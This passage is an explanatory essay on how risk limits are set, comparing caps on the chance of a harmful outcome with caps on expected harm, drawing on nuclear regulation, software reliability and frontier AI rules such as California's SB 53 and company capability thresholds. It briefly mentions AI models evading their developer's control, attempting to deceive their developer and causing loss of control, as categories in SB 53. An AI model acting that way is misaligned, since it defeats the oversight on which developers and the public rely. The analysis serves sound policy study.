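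In a 2011 article revisiting the paper, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that its basic message still held, although faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. With such testing, the main doubts may be whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program detects every wrong answer. They also rejected the common reading that the paper set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

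Some regulators have responded by limiting how much an operator may claim. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure can confirm that figure, and a plant that needs more protection has to add separate safety systems. Civil aviation's software guidelines instead relied on good development practice and set no numerical failure limit, because the available methods could not support one. Relying on good practice is a sensible way to write better software, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹.

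### Averages that a sample misses

When harm is rare and large, the mean of a sample can be far from the true mean. Option D has a 0.05% chance each year of causing 100,000 units of harm, so it has a 61% chance of going 1,000 years without an accident. The sample mean would then be 0, although the true mean is 50 units a year.

| Accidents in 1,000 years of Option D | Probability | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|
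| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 100 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 200 or more |

No possible 1,000-year record has a sample mean equal to the true mean. A researcher would need about 200,000 years of data to reduce the standard deviation of the sample mean to 10% of the true mean.

The rule of three can turn a clean record into an upper bound on expected harm only if the regulator knows how much harm a single accident could do. Suppose a facility causes harm only through accidents, and no accident can exceed M units. After n clean years, its expected annual harm is at most 3M/n with 95% confidence. Showing that expected harm is at most 10 units a year takes 150 clean years if M is 500, and 30,000 if M is 100,000. If M is unknown, no number of clean years is enough, because a rarer and larger accident could always raise expected harm above 10.

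The regulator's chance cap takes about 3,000 clean years to confirm, whatever the size of the accident. It is therefore harder to check than the expected-harm cap when accidents can't exceed 10,000 units, and easier when they can be larger.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

Suppose an engineer who has inspected a plant is 90% confident that its yearly probability of an accident is 10⁻⁵, but sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would raise it to 10⁻². Whether the plant meets a chance cap of 0.1% depends on how the regulator summarises the engineer's belief.

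| Summary of the engineer's belief | Value of p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1009% | just fails |
| Median | 0.001% | passes |
| 95th percentile | 1% | fails |

For next year alone, the mean of p is the right figure because it equals the probability of an accident, 90% × 10⁻⁵ + 10% × 10⁻². A chance cap on a single trial is therefore a limit on the mean of p. A 95%-confidence rule adds another chance cap, on the probability that p exceeds 0.1%.

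Over many years, the mean is no longer enough. Inserting it into the formula for repeated independent trials gives a 64% chance of at least one accident in 1,000 years. But the flaw is either present in all of those years or in none. If it is present, an accident is almost certain, and if not, the chance of one is about 1%. The correct probability is therefore

90% × 1% + 10% × 100% ≈ 11%

The expected number of accidents is about 1 either way. But the plant has a 10% chance of having about ten accidents, and otherwise it probably has none.

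Evidence can change the verdict quickly. After two clean years, the mean falls below 0.1%. After 75, the probability of the flaw falls below 5%, so the plant also passes the 95% rule. The plant needs only 75 clean years, rather than the 3,000 that the rule of three requires, because the engineer was certain that p was either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻².

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a risk estimate can depend on the prior. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old one caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk. A prior centred on the old agent's risk instead gives a mean of 0.022% and a 95th percentile of 0.11%. A regulator with a cap of 0.1%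 would therefore permit the new agent if it used the mean, but narrowly forbid it if it used the 95th percentile.

Even a deliberately high estimate of a probability is not always cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare genetic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the false-positive rate is 3 in 13,000, the conservative upper bound from the rule of three, the chance that the child has the disorder is less than 2%. With their own estimate of 1 in 14,000, the chance is 5.3%. The higher rate lowers the estimated danger because it makes a false alarm a more likely explanation for the positive result.

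### Mean or percentile in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to make this choice when an owner proposes changes to a reactor. The owner submits a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that lists possible accident sequences and estimates their frequencies. One guideline for the result is a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year.

NRC's *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (1997) compares three approaches: test the mean against the guideline, require a stated level of confidence that the true value is below it, or set one goal for the mean and a higher one for the 95th percentile. The staff saw no clear theoretical advantage in any of them and recommended the mean, mainly because NRC's safety goals were meant to be compared with means. In typical assessments, the mean lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile, so testing the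 mean is stricter than testing the median but more lenient than requiring 95% confidence.

The mean can also be the stricter test. Suppose there is a 4% chance that p is 50% and a 96% chance that it is 10⁻⁵. The 95th percentile is 10⁻⁵, well below a cap of 0.1%, but the mean is about 2%, which exceeds the cap. Like any chance cap, a percentile rule does not account for how bad the excluded cases are.

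Means can also be added together, which is a practical advantage. A later NRC guide, revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174, allows owners to add the mean risks from different hazards, such as fires and floods, and NRC calls this mathematically correct. Percentiles generally can't be added this way, as the VaR of the two loans showed.

A mean or a high percentile is no more reliable than the model used to calculate it. The NRC staff warned that the tails of these distributions are partly arbitrary, that both the mean and the high percentiles are sensitive to them, and that different analysts make different assumptions. Statistics also can't measure the risk from accidents the analyst never thought of. The staff therefore recommended combining the mean with calculations that show how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

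### How an operator can game each cap

One way for an operator to pass without reducing harm is to shorten the trial. Option B fails the yearly chance cap, but its chance of an accident in any one month is 0.084%, so it would pass if the regulator let a trial last a month and kept the same thresholds.

Dividing δ by 12 would catch B again, but Option C would now pass if it spread its 11 units of harm evenly over the year, because it would never cause more than 10 in a month. Dividing c by 12 as well would catch C, but it would also forbid a seasonal plant that does 8 units of harm every July and none in other months, even though the yearly cap permits that plant. No simple conversion preserves a chance cap when the trial length changes. A breach of a limit on expected harm is harder to hide this way, because a regulator can add up the monthly figures and compare the total with the yearly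 limit.

The best unit for a limit can be unclear, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Littlewood and Strigini point out that flight-control failures are most likely to affect safety during take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may be more sensible than a limit per hour.

Splitting an activity can defeat caps on single outcomes as well as caps on expected harm. Suppose B's accident is a fire that causes 10 units of harm at each of a depot's 50 tanks. If each tank has its own licence, no licence covers more than 10 units, and the depot passes a chance cap and even a sure cap. The remedy is to apply the cap to the total harm from everything that one event could affect.

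Reactor owners can likewise divide a large increase in risk into many small ones. The NRC staff proposed permitting increases of less than 10⁻⁶ a year in core damage frequency without a detailed assessment of the plant's existing risk. A hundred increases of almost that size would add up to nearly 10⁻⁴ a year, the whole guideline. The staff therefore planned to track the cumulative effect of approved changes. They could not ban all increases, because the models can barely measure changes this small.

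Optimistic models are the hardest to detect, because the regulator may have no data on the accidents they underestimate. Suppose records show that 1% of trials exceed 1 unit of harm, and an analyst must estimate how many exceed 10. If the probability of exceeding x falls by a factor of e for each extra unit, the estimate is about one in a million. If it falls in proportion to 1/√x, the estimate is 0.3%, which is three times the regulator's limit. In 1,000 trials, only about ten will exceed 1 unit, which leaves very little evidence for choosing between the two curves.

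Assuming that failures are independent can make a risk look even smaller. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times higher, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli note that requirements for extreme reliability create a strong incentive to build models that appear to meet them.

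Different false assumptions help an operator pass each cap. Option D's operator gains nothing under the chance cap by understating the size of the accident, as long as the claimed size stays above 10 units. Under the expected-harm cap, claiming 20,000 units of harm instead of 100,000 lowers the calculated expected harm from 50 to 10, which is just enough to pass. A regulator who repeats the calculation for several accident sizes would see that the pass depends on this claim, and could ask for the evidence behind it.

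## Which kind of cap do AI safety frameworks and laws use?

A complete chance cap has a harm level c and a permitted probability δ, and a complete expected-harm cap has a maximum average harm m. Rules for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually lack at least one of these numbers. California and New York have laws that set c but not δ. The leading developers mostly set limits on what a system can do, without stating how much harm they would accept or how often. Researchers have proposed complete caps of both kinds, but with illustrative numbers.

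### A harm level without a probability

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition is taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws.

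This definition fixes c at 50 people or $1 billion per incident but doesn't fix δ, because "foreseeable and material" could mean a 1% chance or a one-in-100,000 chance. It also doesn't give a period, such as a year, over which to measure the chance.

SB 53 also sets no maximum level of risk. Large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The definition determines which risks they have to assess and which incidents they have to report to the state.

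New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Another firm, Davis Polk, notes that both laws have developers explain their own approach to setting thresholds. In an earlier version of the New York bill, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that would leave out a 20% chance of killing thousands of people, because the harm would probably not happen.

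Koessler and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most capable general-purpose models to "take into consideration their severity and probability". This wording covers both c and δ but doesn't set a number for either.

### Thresholds on what a model can do

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base these thresholds on estimates of risk, their models' abilities or other factors, and most chose abilities. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. The research organisation METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies.

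Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were using in July 2026. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Some of the other thresholds sound more like limits on risk:

| Rule | Harm level | Probability or average |
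|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | "foreseeable and material risk" |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | "severe scale" | "additional expected harm" |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | "catastrophic harm" | "no significant increase in likelihood" |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | None stated | None stated |

Google DeepMind's wording is that of an expected-harm cap without m, and Anthropic's is that of a chance cap without c or δ.

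Differences between the frameworks can lead companies to treat similar models differently. In one test, a model must carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both models appeared in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds two months earlier, so no cyberattack threshold applied to Claude Mythos Preview.

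A capability threshold is practical because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it. But capability only shows that harm is possible. Koessler and colleagues note that attackers may lack access to the model, or that society may strengthen its defences. If two companies have equally capable models, and one sells access to anybody while the other lets only fifty employees use it, both models cross the same threshold, but the one on sale is much more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when the threshold is not tied to a particular kind of accident.

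### Pairs of likelihood and severity

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made an early case for stating the acceptable risk directly. One of their examples is a chance cap on the increase in risk, which limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Their definition of a risk threshold also covers a single expected value or a series of likelihood–severity pairs, as on an FN curve.

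They argue that such thresholds keep attention on harm to society, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. A common unit would also help developers spend their safety budgets well. If a company's cyber threshold allowed 10 expected deaths a year and its biological threshold allowed 1,000, it could probably save lives by moving effort from cyber risk to biological risk. Choosing the number in advance makes it harder for executives to see an estimate and then call it acceptable. Developers could still look for cheaper or better safeguards, since the threshold doesn't prescribe any.

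Their main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are very unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody fully understands how the systems work. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on potential attackers. A binding threshold would give companies a reason to keep their estimates low. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack.

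They also consider the objection that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology. They reply that regulators can specify which effects count. Another objection is that someone would have to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be. This is true, but companies already make those decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to cap expected harm, expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would instead limit the probability of a harmful scenario described in words.

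Both of their examples are chance caps. One is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other is a limit of 1% a year on the risk of economic damage below $500 million, though they presumably mean above. The second cap specifies both an amount of harm and a probability but, like any chance cap, would permit a rarer and much larger loss, such as a 0.9% chance of losing $500 billion.

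To make such a cap usable, Campos and colleagues pair a test of the model with a test of its safeguards. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a certain level of security or stop development. A risk model connects the thresholds on the two tests to the acceptable risk, so choosing any two of the three determines the third.

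Tests of this kind can go out of date quickly. By July 2026 the leading models scored about 93% on Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as too easy for measuring further progress.

Campos and colleagues also describe the acceptable risk as a budget that a developer can divide among dangers such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, much as aviation rules divide an allowance for accidents among possible failures.

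### From expected harm to a limit on access

Anterola and colleagues do put numbers into an expected-harm calculation. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. They apply this to the extra cyberattacks that would result if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

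For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year worldwide and assume the model adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of these succeed and each success costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion a year. The same calculation for nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion.

They compare this with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, which they borrow from SB 53 while acknowledging that the law's figure is for a single incident. Meeting the benchmark would require safeguards that cut the harm to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of what it would be under public access. They also estimate the harm for other ways of releasing the model:

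| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, and anyone can download and modify it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's public service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | less than $0.01 billion |

The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own guesses. They chose figures for existing attacks that add up to $500 billion a year, matching an outside estimate of global cybercrime losses that has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the estimated harm from public access varies from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, always above the benchmark. The result for vetted customers is much less robust, because it assumes that vetting and other controls let through only about 0.5% of the harm. At 2%, the total would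 be $1.4 billion.

The calculation also leaves out some effects that would lower the total and others that would raise it. It omits the help AI gives defenders, but even if better defences cancelled all the extra harm from phishing, fraud and other attacks by less skilled criminals, $18.25 billion would remain. It also counts only additional attacks. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, instead of the 10% the researchers assume without AI, the total would rise by another $16 billion.

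### Many small incidents or one large one

The same figures lead to a different result under a cap on single incidents. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion of harm on average: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromise of systems across a whole country ($10 billion). Multiplying the extra attempts by their chances of success gives 0.0026 such incidents a year, or about one in 380 years. These incidents account for only about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

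A chance cap that allowed a 1% yearly probability of an incident above $1 billion would therefore permit public access, although the expected harm is 68 times the benchmark. But this result depends on how much the harm varies within each kind of attack. On the same figures, attacks through software suppliers would succeed about 0.35 times a year, with an average harm of $500 million. If one in ten of these caused more than $1 billion in damage, incidents above $1 billion would happen about 0.038 times a year and the model would exceed the cap.

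Suppose two AI models can each carry out cyberattacks on hospitals without human supervision. Model P causes 20 incidents a year, each killing one patient. Model Q has a 1% chance each year of causing one incident that kills 2,000.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | 20 |
| Expected-harm cap of 10 deaths a year | fails | fails |
| Expected-harm cap of 30 deaths a year | passes | passes |
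| Yearly chance of more than 50 deaths in one incident | 0 | 1% |

Unlike an expected-harm cap, the definition in SB 53 can distinguish P from Q, because P never kills more than 50 people at once. P would fall outside the definition even if it killed 20,000 people a year, one at a time. Q causes incidents that are large enough, but its risk counts as catastrophic only if 1% a year is "material". Q would exceed the limit if δ were 0.1%, but not if δ were 2%.

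This narrow focus is defensible because other laws already deal with deaths that happen one at a time, and California wrote SB 53 for disasters too large to put right afterwards. But SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and it can be hard to tell what counts as one. If copies of a model attack 100 hospitals in the same week and one patient dies in each, a court could count that as one incident with 100 deaths or as 100 incidents with one death each.

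### Three triggers that don't depend on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen cyber safeguards as soon as a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. This trigger is a capability threshold and doesn't use their dollar figures. Their reason for choosing it is that no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack.

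They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so a single success in ten attempts would still trigger the safeguards. The test can also miss dangerous models, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

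They found too little evidence to calculate expected harm from biological weapons. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, so the probability of success is the product of each step's probability, given success in the earlier steps. Sophisticated modern attacks are too rare for anyone to check estimates of these probabilities, the number of attempts or the likely number of deaths against past cases. Existing tests also concentrate on the early steps, where information is the main obstacle, and provide less evidence about the practical steps that are more likely to stop an attack.

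They sketch a future trigger based on how much a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success. For example, safeguards might apply if the chance at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated estimates, mainly because of help with the practical steps. Anthropic has tried measuring this kind of help with experts. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a threshold of 2. The samples were small, though, and Anthropic judged the next version slightly less helpful.

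A trigger based on a ratio limits neither the probability of harm nor the average harm. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than doubling a 1% chance. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about increases in risk generally, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The third trigger concerns AI systems that automate AI research. Such automation could make other dangers worse, because new abilities might arrive faster than people can build defences against them. Anterola and colleagues consider an expected-harm calculation infeasible because this automation has no precedent and no single route to harm. They instead propose a limit on the speed of AI progress, which a model crosses if it raises that speed to at least five times the past trend for at least three months.

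They derived this from the companies' own rules. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of progress, which they take as lasting a year. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months", which they take to mean three. Measured in months of normal progress, the extra progress is the same:

(2 − 1) × 12 = (5 − 1) × 3 = 12

The two rules still differ in some cases. Progress at three times the normal rate for years would cross Anthropic's threshold but never the proposed one. Progress in early 2026 was close to that rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, its best model improved by 16 points in the 134 days before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year. The proposed limit would not have applied, but a year of progress at that speed would exceed Anthropic's doubling, although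 Anthropic's rule also requires that automation be a plausible cause.

### When every model passes

SB 53 and most company frameworks assess one model or one developer at a time, so the risks they permit can add up, as they do when an operator splits an activity. If a law allowed each of 20 models an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% a year. This can happen without deliberate splitting, because competing companies release separate models.

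A regulator could set one limit for all models together and divide it among developers. Koessler and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which American regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch has one operator, who can trade one hazard against another, whereas AI developers compete and don't share their risk estimates. Adding up the models' risks can also overstate the total, because an attacker who could use any of five models needs only one.

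Many developers therefore measure *marginal risk*, the increase in risk over some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually right for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. But companies choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

If the baseline is the previous model, a cap on added risk doesn't limit total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year without AI, and a rule lets each new model raise that chance by at most 0.25 percentage points over the previous model. Ten models that each add 0.2 points would all pass, but together they would triple the chance to 3% a year. Ziosi and colleagues compare this gradual increase to the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

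A limit on marginal risk can also miss risk that competitors could each cause. Suppose either of two companies could raise the yearly risk from 1% to 3% by releasing its model, and the second release would add nothing because attackers need only one model. Each model has a marginal risk of zero compared with a world that already contains the other, so both pass and neither company counts as responsible for the two extra percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

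A fixed baseline avoids both results. OpenAI's biological threshold has one, since it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Similarly, Anterola and colleagues fix the period for measuring the normal rate of AI progress because a trend that kept rising could hide an acceleration. But with a fixed baseline, a company may fail a test because of a risk it can't remove. In the example with two companies, withdrawing one model would leave the risk at 3%.

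### Can unreliable estimates support a binding limit?

The estimates are poor. Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the probability that an AI-assisted attacker completes an attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview's results in the simulation suggest 60%. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, taken from a study of a similar kind of attack, gives 8.4%. They use the higher figure and don't explain the sevenfold difference.

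Because of such problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a model. An estimate above the acceptable level could also lead to further tests, or require the developer to notify its board or a regulator. They would give risk estimates more weight as estimation methods improve.

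This avoids stopping a release because of one doubtful number, but developers still need the number. A developer who adds safeguards when a model scores 60% on a test, but not when it scores 40%, has already made a judgment about risk. Campos and colleagues object that companies currently make such judgments implicitly, where outsiders can't examine them. Like Koessler and colleagues, they think regulators are better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

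Rough estimates can also be good enough when the result is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the harm from public access would have to be 68 times too high for the true harm to meet their benchmark. Their estimate for vetted customers would only have to be about three times too low for the true harm to exceed the benchmark. A regulator could treat these results as a reason to refuse public access and to ask for more evidence about vetted customers. But errors in the inputs multiply, so the total would be 68 times too high if the number of extra attacks, their success rate and the harm from each were all just over four times too high.

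Some better data may come from the incident reports that SB 53 requires. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them from January 2027. The reports cover catastrophes, attempts by a model to deceive its developer, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen models or loss of control. They don't cover ordinary phishing, fraud and malware, which make up 73% of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate.
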